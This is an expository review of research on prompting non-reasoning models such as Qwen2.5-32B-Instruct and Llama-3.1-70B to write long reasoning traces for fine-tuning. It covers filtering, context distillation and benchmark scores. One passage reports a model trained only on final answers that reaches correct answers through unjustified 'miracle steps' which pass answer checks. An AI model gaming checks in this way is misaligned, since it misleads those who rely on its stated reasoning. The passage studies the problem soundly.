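# Whether non-reasoning language models can be prompted to write training data that teaches reasoning

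## Non-reasoning and reasoning models, and what it means to induce reasoning

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers usually set in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Further training on instructions paired with good responses turns it into an *instruction-tuned* model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B is a base model with 32 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is its instruction-tuned version.

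An instruction-tuned model of this sort answers a mathematics problem by writing a few steps and then an answer. The steps are its *chain of thought*. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the older finding that a prompt alone, with no change to the weights, can draw out such steps and improve the answers. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a far longer chain of thought, tries several approaches and revises its work before it answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek's R1 followed within months. All three are *reasoning models*, and their long chains of thought are *reasoning traces*. A model that answers directly or after a short worked solution is a *non-reasoning model*. The label describes a style of output, and a non-reasoning model can still solve quite hard problems.

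A small invented problem shows the difference. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6, but not by both? A non-reasoning model might write:

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. The 8 multiples of 12 are on both lists. Removing them from each list leaves 17 + 8 = 25.

A reasoning model might write:

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. The overlap is the 8 multiples of 12, so 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. Wait, let me try that on a smaller range. Up to 12, the numbers that qualify are 4, 6 and 8, so the count should be 3. My formula gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. It still counts 12 once, and 12 should not count at all. So I take the overlap away twice, which gives 25 + 16 − 16 = 25. Alternatively, I can go in blocks of twelve. Each block has 3 such numbers, so the eight blocks up to 96 have 24. Then 100 is one more, which makes 25 again.

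*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) calls the first style linear thinking and the second backtracking thinking. On a problem this easy, the second style mostly wastes tokens. It is useful on problems where the first approach a model tries usually fails, and a real trace there may run to thousands of tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such models, describes a typical trace in which the model defines the problem, breaks it into parts, and then repeatedly reconsiders its work before settling on an answer.

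Developers have two main ways to produce this behaviour. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model further on prompts paired with finished outputs, which makes those outputs more likely. When another model, the *teacher*, wrote the outputs, the procedure is called *distillation*, and the model in training is the *student*. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward for correctness on the final answer alone, so backtracking can spread only if it leads to more right answers.

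DeepSeek showed with R1 that reinforcement learning could produce long reasoning by itself. Hu and colleagues also report that training was slow, the outputs lacked structure, and the model mixed languages. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on long solutions beforehand, called a *cold start*, fixed these problems, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning became the dominant approach. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore normally require long solutions that a person or a model has to write.

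### Why look for data without a reasoning teacher

Training data that teaches reasoning usually comes from an existing reasoning model. For *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, for example, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 3.2 million long solutions by running DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on problems from an internet forum. Several groups have asked whether a non-reasoning model could write such data if given instructions or examples. A long chain of thought obtained this way is a *prompted solution*.

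Cost is one reason to have a non-reasoning model write reasoning data. Du and colleagues point out that human-written reasoning is slow and expensive to produce, while a non-reasoning model generates text at scale with little effort. The saving over using a reasoning model as the teacher is less obvious. *One Missing Piece for Open-Source Reasoning Models* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites the high prices that developers charge for access to closed reasoning models, but anyone with the hardware can download and run DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B.

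Independence from existing reasoning models matters more. Chae and colleagues call continued reliance on them "a critical limitation", since a student can be distilled from R1 only if R1 already exists. Developers of closed models also protect their reasoning traces. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, reports in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that companies typically hide the full chain of thought from users and that covert distillation often breaks their terms of use. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes the company's defences, which include protecting exact reasoning traces. At the frontier, a teacher better than the model in training may not exist, as *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) observes. Prompted data would reduce the dependence on other developers' models but would not end it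 unless developers prompted their own, since a model such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also belongs to somebody else.

The third reason is scientific. Pang, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *BOLT* that distillation leaves it uncertain how to develop the ability systematically, and copying a behaviour does little to explain it. One hypothesis is that models already have the component skills after pre-training. Yeo and colleagues searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used for pre-training, for phrases typical of sudden self-correction. Many matches came from discussion forums, where several people propose approaches, find faults in them and start again. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly recombines skills that the model absorbed from text like this. Hu and colleagues cite related evidence that the internal activations of base models already contain a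 direction associated with backtracking.

If that is right, a good prompt might combine the parts into data worth training on. But if reinforcement learning adds something that no prompt can reach, prompted solutions will look like reasoning but teach little of it. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the particular prompt may be at fault.

### The pipeline

The experiments follow roughly the same steps. A researcher prompts the teacher to work at length, try alternatives and check itself, sometimes including *in-context examples*, which are worked solutions for the teacher to imitate. The teacher then attempts each problem many times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A filter discards the attempts that fail a test, most often whether the final answer matches the known one. Sampling many outputs and keeping only those that pass is called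 *rejection sampling*. The researcher then uses the remaining attempts for supervised fine-tuning of a student, usually a base model or an instruction-tuned model, and tests the student on new problems. Some groups edit the solutions before fine-tuning or join them from separately generated steps, and the results are called *constructed solutions*. Some groups also continue with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

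### The measures and the benchmark

Du and colleagues let each model attempt every test problem 64 times and report two numbers. The first, *pass@1*, is the average accuracy of a single attempt. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when attempt $j$ at problem $i$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, then for 256 problems

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{256 \times 64}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\sum_{j=1}^{64} c_{ij}.$$

The second, *maj@64*, is the share of problems for which the most common final answer among the 64 attempts is correct.

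Maj@64 can change while pass@1 stays the same. Suppose that 24 of 64 attempts at the counting problem above end in the correct answer, 25, while 16 end in 33 and the other 24 scatter over various numbers. The problem contributes 24/64, or 0.375, to the pass@1 average and counts as solved under maj@64. If 30 attempts end in 33 and 24 still end in 25, the contribution to pass@1 is unchanged, but the problem counts as unsolved under maj@64. Majority voting therefore favours a model whose mistakes vary over one that keeps making the same mistake. Some studies also use *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves, which is an upper limit on the accuracy of any method of choosing among those attempts.

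The test problems come from Comp-Math-24-25, a benchmark that Moshkov and colleagues assembled while preparing for a mathematics competition for AI systems. Its 256 problems are from two contests for strong secondary-school students. Sixty are from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 30 each from 2024 and 2025. The other 196 are from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with 68 from February 2024, 62 from November 2024 and 66 from February 2025. Each problem has a single numerical answer, which makes marking simple. Moshkov and colleagues excluded proofs and questions that give partial credit for a close estimate.

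They used only recent contests to reduce contamination, the risk that a model was trained on the problems. This works only partly for the Qwen2.5 models that Du and colleagues use, because 98 of the 256 problems (AIME 2024 and the February 2024 HMMT) were already public when Alibaba released those models in September 2024. The benchmark is also small. One problem is worth about 0.4 percentage points of maj@64, and for a model that solves a fifth of the set, chance in the selection of problems alone gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so small differences between two students on this test mean little.

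### Two definitions of reasoning

Du and colleagues use performance to judge whether training has turned a base model into a reasoning model. They define a base model as operating in "reasoning mode" if, after minimal training on long chains of thought, it significantly outperforms a much larger non-reasoning model on hard mathematics. They train Qwen2.5-32B and compare it with Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a model specialized for mathematics with more than twice as many weights. A few dozen reasoning traces are enough to produce the effect. Because so few examples can hardly teach much new mathematics, Du and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in how the model approaches problems.

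This definition has the advantage that nobody needs to judge what counts as reflection. However, a student could pick up every habit of a reasoning model and still fail the test because it makes too many algebra mistakes. Du and colleagues apply the definition to students with 7 and 14 billion weights, and conclude from their scores that they did not effectively enter reasoning mode. It is unclear from a score whether such a student works in the old style or works in the new style badly. Fine-tuning might also raise a base model's score without giving it a new strategy, for example by teaching it to finish its solutions and state an answer clearly. The large baseline guards against this to some extent, though the definition sets no margin for "significantly". A better score is also weaker evidence of a new strategy when the training set is larger, which matters for prompted data because researchers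 can generate so much of it.

Yeo and colleagues define a long chain of thought as one that is longer than usual and also shows more sophisticated behaviour, of which they name two kinds. In *branching and backtracking*, the model explores several paths and returns to an earlier point when one proves wrong. In *error validation and correction*, it detects and repairs mistakes or inconsistencies in its intermediate steps. The second solution to the counting problem meets all these criteria except perhaps length, and the first meets none.

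These behaviours are hard to recognise in text. The easy method is to count words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively". Yeo and colleagues use it but advise care, because a base model may already produce such patterns before any reinforcement learning. They are similarly cautious about length, which can rise during training for reasons unrelated to exploration. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a list of such words in two small reasoning models and found that the models could still verify and revise their work. Counting words therefore misses checks that carry no marker, and it also includes uses of "wait" that involve no check.

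*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) labels each step of a trace by what the step does, regardless of its tone. A step counts as verification if it pauses to double-check a calculation or condition while keeping to the current path, and as backtracking if it rejects the path because of an error or dead end. Even these labels don't show whether a check affected the answer. Hu and colleagues report that some researchers think reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing, while others think it is often superficial.

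The definitions also differ in that Yeo and colleagues describe a text, while Du and colleagues describe a model after training. Prompted solutions can fully meet the first definition, since the prompt can explicitly ask for backtracking and error correction, but a student trained on them may still not meet the second. The student's score therefore has to be the test of whether such data teach reasoning, and the behaviours in the text are useful mainly as evidence about why a given set of solutions worked or failed.

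## Prompting a non-reasoning model for long solutions

Du and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct over the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct because the general model follows instructions better, and a prompt for long solutions has to override the way a model normally writes. They took 50 problems from an internet forum for competition mathematics, mostly between AIME and the USA Mathematical Olympiad in difficulty, and had the model attempt each one 1,024 times under each of two prompts. The *instruction-only prompt* describes how to write, and the *example prompt* adds 20 worked solutions to the same description.

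### The instructions

Du and colleagues tell the model to write down its thinking as it approaches the problem, in an exploratory, conversational way. They give it five guidelines: think aloud, starting from intuitive observations; doubt itself, and acknowledge and correct its errors; try different approaches and compare them; check the final answer by putting it back into the conditions of the problem; and avoid a textbook style. For most of these, the prompt also supplies wording, such as "Hmm, let me see..." and "Hold on, let me backtrack and see where I went wrong." The solution has to end with a boxed answer, which a program can find and mark.

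After stating the problem, Du and colleagues also tell the model that they care more about the process than the solution. They ask it to record similar problems that came to mind and approaches it considered before starting, and to correct any mistake without erasing it. They ask for as much detail as possible but set no target length.

A model can satisfy much of this with wording alone. Here is an invented response to the earlier problem of counting the numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6 but not by both:

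> Hmm, let me see. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. Wait, does that count anything twice? Yes, the 8 multiples of 12 are on both lists, so I take them off each list and get 17 + 8 = 25. Alright, let me make sure. 17 plus 8 is 25, so this checks out!

The response includes thinking aloud, self-questioning and a check of the answer, but it is still the short solution with remarks added. The final check repeats the last sum, so it would not have caught a wrong method that gave 33. In the reasoning trace shown earlier, testing the formula on the numbers up to 12, where the right count was easy to see, exposed the error.

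Asking a model to leave its mistakes visible has a similar weakness, because a model can correct a mistake only if it makes one and detects it. If it solves a problem on the first try, it must either ignore the request or insert a fake error. It will make errors and miss them when a problem is far too hard for it. Real corrections come from problems of intermediate difficulty, and a prompt does little to improve a model's ability to detect its errors on those.

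### Twenty borrowed examples

The example prompt supplies what a description leaves out. Its 20 worked solutions are reasoning traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, the same ones that Du and colleagues used elsewhere to fine-tune a base model directly. They had picked traces of roughly 3,000 tokens, and the averages for their sets of traces run from 3,400 to 3,800. Twenty of them therefore occupy between

$$20 \times 3{,}400 = 68{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad 20 \times 3{,}800 = 76{,}000$$

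tokens, before the guidelines and the problem itself.

The prompt is more than twice as long as any sequence the model was trained on. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba pre-trained models of this family on sequences of 4,096 tokens, then extended the length to 32,768, which was also the limit for instruction fine-tuning. The prompt still fits because two techniques applied after training let the model accept up to 131,072 tokens.

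The example prompt also loses some of the independence from reasoning models that makes prompted data attractive. Anyone who uses it needs a reasoning model, or at least 20 of its traces, and could fine-tune on those traces instead. The prompt tests whether a non-reasoning model can turn a few traces into thousands.

### What came out

Du and colleagues kept only solutions that had the right answer and were between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens long. These averaged 1,162 tokens under the instruction-only prompt and 1,214 under the example prompt. Both averages are just above the minimum, so most of these solutions must be close to it, and the filter had already removed any that were shorter. Adding 20 examples, each about three times as long as the typical solution that passed, raised the average by 52 tokens, less than 5%.

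Du and colleagues also conclude that prompting alone did not get the model to write solutions with real self-verification, intermediate checks or illustrative cases. They give no count of these behaviours, so it is hard to tell whether checks were rare or, as in the invented response above, frequent but empty.

The way Alibaba trained the model may partly explain this. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* notes that responses after post-training (the instruction-tuning stages) often stay under 2,000 tokens, and that the developers added special data to allow outputs of up to 8,192. They included conciseness among the criteria for a good response when they built the reward model for reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, they kept only responses that every automatic check judged flawless. A solution that takes a wrong turn and recovers would probably have rarely passed. If so, the prompts asked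 for a kind of text that training had discouraged. Du and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### BOLT's ten constructed examples

Pang and colleagues also use examples, but they constructed their own ten for BOLT. Each has a query, *internal thoughts* (the long chain of thought) and an *external solution* (the part meant for the user). Special markers separate the thoughts from the solution. The generator is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta with 70 billion weights. It receives the examples and a new query, and writes internal thoughts and an external solution in the same format.

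Pang and colleagues chose this design after others had failed. Describing the desired behaviour in instructions did not reliably produce long chains of thought, and neither did multi-agent set-ups, in which several copies of a model work on a response together. A smaller generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was too weak for the task even with examples. Du and colleagues tried only one teacher, with 32 billion weights, so their results don't show whether a larger one would have written better solutions.

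Ten examples take little effort to make, but their source affects how independent the method is. Pang and colleagues say they created the examples. However, for an experiment that starts from a base model, they state that training used no human-annotated data and no data synthesized by proprietary models, except for the in-context examples. This wording leaves open whether people wrote the examples or a closed model helped. The method would be fully independent of existing reasoning models only if people wrote them without that help.

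BOLT also covers far more than competition mathematics, with queries from nine public collections of instructions that include general conversation, code and mathematics. Many of these queries have no single correct answer, which makes it harder to judge whether the internal thoughts improved the response. A sample response in the BOLT paper shows the difficulty. A 28-year-old asks whether to save for retirement in a Roth account, where income tax is due before the contribution, or in a traditional account, where it is due on withdrawal. The query assumes that tax rates stay the same. The internal thoughts define both accounts, list several considerations and work out a yearly contribution of $11,250. They also contain the backwards argument that someone in a higher tax bracket now than in retirement might benefit from paying the tax now, followed a few lines later by the correct point that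 a falling tax rate favours the traditional account. The response does not mention the contradiction, and its external solution recommends the Roth account and repeats the backwards argument.

This response has the form Pang and colleagues wanted, including an analysis of the question and several changes of direction beginning with "However". But it lacks the error correction that Yeo and colleagues include in their definition of a long chain of thought. One sample is not enough to tell how common such lapses are in BOLT's data. BOLT's students did improve on broad tests of response quality, as a later section describes.

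### The same examples at answer time

Both groups rely on a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Du and colleagues tested that ability by giving Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the 20 QwQ traces in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, and having each model attempt the 256 problems of Comp-Math-24-25. The table compares the results with those of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on the same number of QwQ traces, and of the larger mathematical model without any traces.

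| Model | Use of the 20 traces | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | in the prompt | 5.38% | 13.28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | in the prompt | 9.62% | 13.28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | fine-tuning | 17.10% | 27.73% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | none | 11.72% | 16.14% |

On a single attempt, the base model was right about three times as often after fine-tuning on the traces as with the traces in its prompt. With the traces in the prompt, neither model reached the 72-billion-weight baseline, so neither met Du and colleagues' definition of reasoning mode. The instruction-tuned model was right nearly twice as often as the base model on a single attempt, but each solved 34 problems under majority voting.

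Du and colleagues do not report how Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores on this benchmark with no examples, so the 9.62% does not show whether the traces raised its score, lowered it or made no difference.

Other experiments suggest that the examples made little difference. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights up to four example solutions, written by either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger non-reasoning model. On the GSM8K and MATH mathematics problems, these examples usually beat ordinary short ones but brought little or no gain over a plain instruction to reason step by step. The models did not pick up self-reflection from R1's solutions. The researchers then replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" or shuffled all the words. In most settings accuracy barely fell,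 and the largest model sometimes did as well with half the tokens replaced. They conclude that these models largely ignore the content of worked examples and follow the instruction.

The one reliable effect Cheng and colleagues found was that examples taught the models to end their responses in a form that some marking programs could read, because those programs take the last number in a response as its answer. Once the researchers corrected the marking, most of the advantage of examples disappeared. Only older or very small models, such as Llama-2-7B, still solved more problems with examples than without. This fits the pattern in the prompted solutions, where models can copy a layout from examples, such as BOLT's two-part format, more easily than a way of working. However, GSM8K and MATH are much easier than Comp-Math-24-25, and a model that already solves most problems has less to gain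 from imitation.

Adding more examples does not clearly help either. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with up to 128 worked solutions. As the number of examples grew, non-reasoning models' accuracy on reasoning problems was unstable and often fell, even for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a close relative of BOLT's generator, but QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved steadily. Qwen3-14B, which can reason at length before answering, improved from 66.18% to 73.07% on geometry problems when the number of examples rose from 16 to 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew. Chung and colleagues suggest that reasoning models can extract a procedure from the examples, while non-reasoning models depend more on surface similarity. Most of the examples were the short solutions that come with the problem sets, so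 the result applies only loosely to a prompt full of QwQ traces. Still, it suggests that reasoning models learn better from long worked examples, which would put a non-reasoning teacher at a disadvantage.

Whole traces can be poor examples even for a reasoning model. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-8B's own earlier problems and solutions in its prompt, and its accuracy on new mathematics problems fell from 75.1% to 70.5%. When they replaced these with a few general lessons that the model had condensed from each solution, accuracy rose to 77.4%. They had not checked the earlier solutions against known answers, so errors in them may account for some of the fall. Neither group that prompted for reasoning data tried using lessons from reasoning traces. The instruction-only prompt comes closest, but it gives advice about manner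 rather than mathematical lessons like those that helped Qwen3-8B, such as using remainders to find a repeating pattern.

### Context distillation and the teacher's ceiling

The accuracy of a prompted teacher matters because fine-tuning on its outputs trains a model to behave without the prompt as the teacher behaves with it. This is called *context distillation*. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used it to avoid keeping a long prompt in the model's context at all times. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended it to worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

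Write $x$ for a problem, $C$ for the prompt with its guidelines and examples, and $y$ for a complete solution. The teacher writes $y$ with probability $p_T(y \mid C, x)$. The student, which sees only the problem, writes it with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Context distillation adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid C, x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

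The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution over solutions departs from the teacher's, and is zero only when the two are the same. Written out, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid C, x)}\big[\log p_T(y \mid C, x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first logarithm does not depend on $\theta$, so minimising the loss means making the teacher's solutions as probable as possible for the student. Supervised fine-tuning on a sample of those solutions does the same, so fine-tuning on prompted solutions is context distillation by sampling. Snell and colleagues start the teacher and student from the same weights, whereas Du and colleagues use an instruction-tuned teacher and a base-model student, and also filter the solutions.

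The loss reaches zero when $p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid C, x)$ for every problem and solution. The student is then right exactly as often as the prompted teacher. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) treats the prompted model as the theoretical upper limit, and Snell and colleagues call the teacher's score "generally an upper-bound". In one of their experiments, a teacher with task instructions and examples in its prompt scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Without the prompt, the student scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after, closing about three quarters of the gap.

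The limit is approximate, and students sometimes exceed it. Ye and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a prompt for recognising hateful and unsafe statements. Its accuracy was 30.7% without the prompt, 69.5% with it, and 83.3% after ordinary context distillation. The margins were smaller on mathematics. Qwen3-8B reached 77.6% with lessons in its prompt, 78.5% after ordinary context distillation, and 79.7% with Ye and colleagues' own method, in which the student writes the solutions and the prompted teacher grades each token. They attribute such gains to the additional problems that the student sees in training. In the mathematics experiments, they saved the student at intervals and reported the version with the best test score, which slightly inflates the student's results.

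Filtering can raise the ceiling too. If $A_x$ is the set of solutions to problem $x$ that pass the filter, the student learns from

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_T(y \mid C, x)}{\sum_{y' \in A_x} p_T(y' \mid C, x)} \quad \text{for } y \in A_x,$$

and never sees the rest. With a filter for correct answers, every training solution ends correctly, however rarely the teacher managed it. On new problems no filter helps the student, so it gains only if the surviving solutions share habits that also work elsewhere. The filter can make a teacher's better habits more common in the data, but it cannot add one that the teacher never shows.

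With the example prompt, which contained 20 traces, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 9.62% of attempts correctly on Comp-Math-24-25. A student that copied this behaviour perfectly would be right about 10% of the time, compared with 17.10% for the student fine-tuned directly on 20 traces. Prompted solutions could do better only if the filter selected solutions that were better than the teacher's average.

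## Filtering the solutions by correctness and length

A non-reasoning teacher rarely writes the kind of solution the researcher wants, so the researcher has to filter its output. In rejection sampling, the teacher attempts each problem $N$ times, and the researcher keeps the attempts that meet criteria such as a correct final answer and a length limit.

The formula at the end of the previous section describes what remains for a single problem. Filtering also changes the mix of problems. Write $a(x)$ for the *acceptance rate* of problem $x$, the probability that one attempt at it passes:

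$$a(x) = \sum_{y \in A_x} p_T(y \mid C, x).$$

On average $N a(x)$ attempts pass, so problem $x$ supplies a share $a(x)/\sum_{x'} a(x')$ of the kept data. Multiplying this share by $q(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid C, x)/a(x)$ gives the distribution of problems and solutions that the student learns from:

$$q(x, y) = \frac{p_T(y \mid C, x)}{\sum_{x'} a(x')} \quad \text{for } y \in A_x.$$

Filtering scales the probability of every passing solution by the same factor, so it doesn't change how often one appears relative to another. If the teacher writes a plain solution 50 times as often as one with a real correction, and both pass, the ratio in the training data is still 50 to 1.

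### What survived the filter

Du and colleagues generated 1,024 outputs for each of 50 problems, or 51,200 per prompt. They kept the correct ones that were between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens long, which left 2,499 (4.9%) from the instruction-only prompt and 4,953 (9.7%) from the example prompt. They do not report how many outputs failed on correctness and how many on length, so the 20 examples may have doubled the yield by making the teacher more accurate or by making more of its solutions long enough.

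Every solution has at least 1,000 tokens, so the average lengths limit how many solutions can be much longer. Solutions from the instruction-only prompt average 1,162 tokens, which is 162 above the minimum. A solution of 2,000 tokens or more is at least 1,000 above it, so at most 162/1,000, or 16%, of the set can be that long. For the example prompt, with an average of 1,214 tokens, the limit is 21%. By the same argument, at most 165 of the 2,499 instruction-only solutions and 433 of the 4,953 example-prompt solutions can be as long as the average trace in Du and colleagues' set of 50 from QwQ (3,444 tokens). The real numbers are probably much lower, since these limits assume that all the other solutions are exactly 1,000 tokens long.

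If most of the solutions that pass the filter are just above the minimum length, many correct solutions probably fell just below it. The length test then selects the longer solutions among those the teacher ordinarily writes. A solution can be long because the problem needs a long calculation or because the teacher padded its text, and neither involves exploration.

### How far a filter can enrich a rare behaviour

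Suppose that a share $r$ of the outputs contains real backtracking, and that these outputs pass the filter $k$ times as often as the others. Their share of the kept data is then

$$r' = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

If $r$ = 0.5% and $k$ = 2, both invented values, filtering raises the share to 0.995%. In a set the size of Du and colleagues' first one, 256 of the 51,200 outputs would contain real backtracking. About 25 of the 2,499 kept solutions would contain it, and the other 2,474 would show the student how to solve problems without backtracking.

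The benefit of a larger $k$ is limited, because even if all 256 passed, they would make up 10% of the 2,499 solutions. In general, a filter that keeps a fraction $a$ of the outputs can raise a behaviour's share from $r$ to at most $r/a$. A strict filter can therefore raise the share more than a lenient one, but it leaves a smaller data set.

$k$ could also be below 1. A teacher backtracks when it has gone wrong, which happens more on problems that are hard for it, and it also fails those problems more often. The answer check would then remove backtracking from the data, while the length test would tend to keep it because false starts add tokens. It is unclear which effect is larger, because Du and colleagues did not count these behaviours before or after filtering.

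### What an answer check misses

An answer check tests only the end of a solution. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had people read solutions with correct final answers step by step, looking for jumps in the argument, errors of logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. Flawed solutions were more common on harder problems and, on AIME problems, more common from general models than from specialized mathematical ones. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which BOLT uses as its generator, had a higher rate of flawed solutions than a mathematical model with only 1.5 billion weights. The general models were all from Meta's Llama family and the mathematical ones from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the gap may partly reflect the developer. Still, Du and colleagues used a general model on problems of AIME difficulty and above,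 where an answer check should be least reliable.

Some flawed solutions look like exploration. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. In one problem, the model has to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tries a pair and finds a contradiction, tries a second pair and finds another, then announces a different approach and writes down the correct pair without deriving it. It tests this pair only for $n = 1$ and declares it the sole solution. The solution passes an answer check and would score highly on a count of abandoned attempts.

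Mang and colleagues suspect that models often recall such answers from pre-training. They had the model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was on the list for 83% of the problems where a solution had jumped to the answer, compared with 63% of those where the reasoning was flawed in other ways. Du and colleagues took their problems from a public forum, so their teacher may have seen some of the answers too, and with 1,024 attempts it had many chances to produce one it remembered.

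The problem is similar outside mathematics. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audits the steps in a model's answers to medical questions before and after distillation. On 784 questions that the model got right both times, 22.1% of the steps were wrong before distillation and 37.5% after, excluding steps that the audit could not settle. These questions are multiple choice, so it is easier to reach a right answer through bad reasoning than in a competition problem.

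### The pull toward easy problems

Easy problems dominate the data because each problem's share is proportional to its acceptance rate. In Du and colleagues' experiment, five problems whose solutions passed half the time would have supplied 2,560 solutions, more than the whole instruction-only set. Du and colleagues report no limit on solutions per problem and no breakdown by problem.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used data set for which GPT-3.5 wrote new solutions to existing problems. In one part of the data set, 51.1% of the hardest problems had no new solution. The hardest level was the largest group among the original problems but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions. Teachers tend to be either very good or very bad at a given problem, which makes the imbalance worse. When *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues,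 2026) sampled repeatedly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%.

This matters for prompted solutions because a teacher has nothing to correct on a problem that it always solves. More attempts bring in harder problems. When Tong and colleagues gave a mathematical model with 7 billion weights more than 100 attempts at each of a set of competition problems, it found a correct answer to 90% of them. But if every problem gets the same number of attempts, the easy ones still supply most of the data.

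Tong and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they sampled until each problem had 40 correct solutions. In the second, they set a higher target for harder problems, up to 192 for the hardest. Both capped the number of attempts. On average over six mathematical benchmarks, students trained on either set beat students trained on an ordinary rejection-sampled set of about the same size. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme that uses less compute, in which only the problems the teacher has not yet solved go on to another round with more attempts, for example 2, then 10, then 100. None of this work used long solutions with exploration, so it shows that the bias lowers accuracy in ordinary mathematical training but only suggests that it does so here.

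### BOLT's filter

Many of BOLT's queries have no known answer to compare with, so Pang and colleagues use a *reward model*, a model trained to score responses by quality. They first use rules to discard responses that break the format of the in-context examples. The reward model then scores the external solution in each remaining response. They drop responses that score below the 30th percentile and keep the highest-scoring response to each query. This leaves 220,000 training examples.

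The score doesn't cover the internal thoughts, which are what the student is meant to learn, so two responses with the same external solution get the same score even if one reached it by careful checking and the other by rambling. The answer check has the same weakness, although a reward model at least scores the whole explanation given to the user and not just a number. Reward models for finished answers were already available, but Pang and colleagues point out that training one to evaluate long thoughts would require long chains of thought.

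Keeping one response per query prevents easy queries from crowding out the others. The 30% cut may still remove hard queries disproportionately, because it compares scores across the whole set. A query disappears if every response to it scores poorly, which is more likely for hard queries.

### Correctness and length in reasoning traces

Du and colleagues also tested whether correctness and length matter, but with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview instead of prompted solutions. They had 512 traces for each of the same 50 problems, drew several sets of 50 traces from this pool, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set. One set contained only traces whose answers were in the proper form but wrong. Four others each contained one correct trace per problem, chosen by length.

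| Training set (50 QwQ traces) | Average length in tokens | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,433 | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| Wrong answers | 3,303 | 21.21% | 33.59% |
| Correct, about 2,000 tokens | 2,421 | 19.67% | 26.95% |
| Correct, about 4,000 tokens | 4,008 | 21.82% | 33.98% |
| Correct, about 6,000 tokens | 6,049 | 23.30% | 34.77% |
| Correct, about 8,000 tokens | 7,898 | 22.25% | 37.11% |

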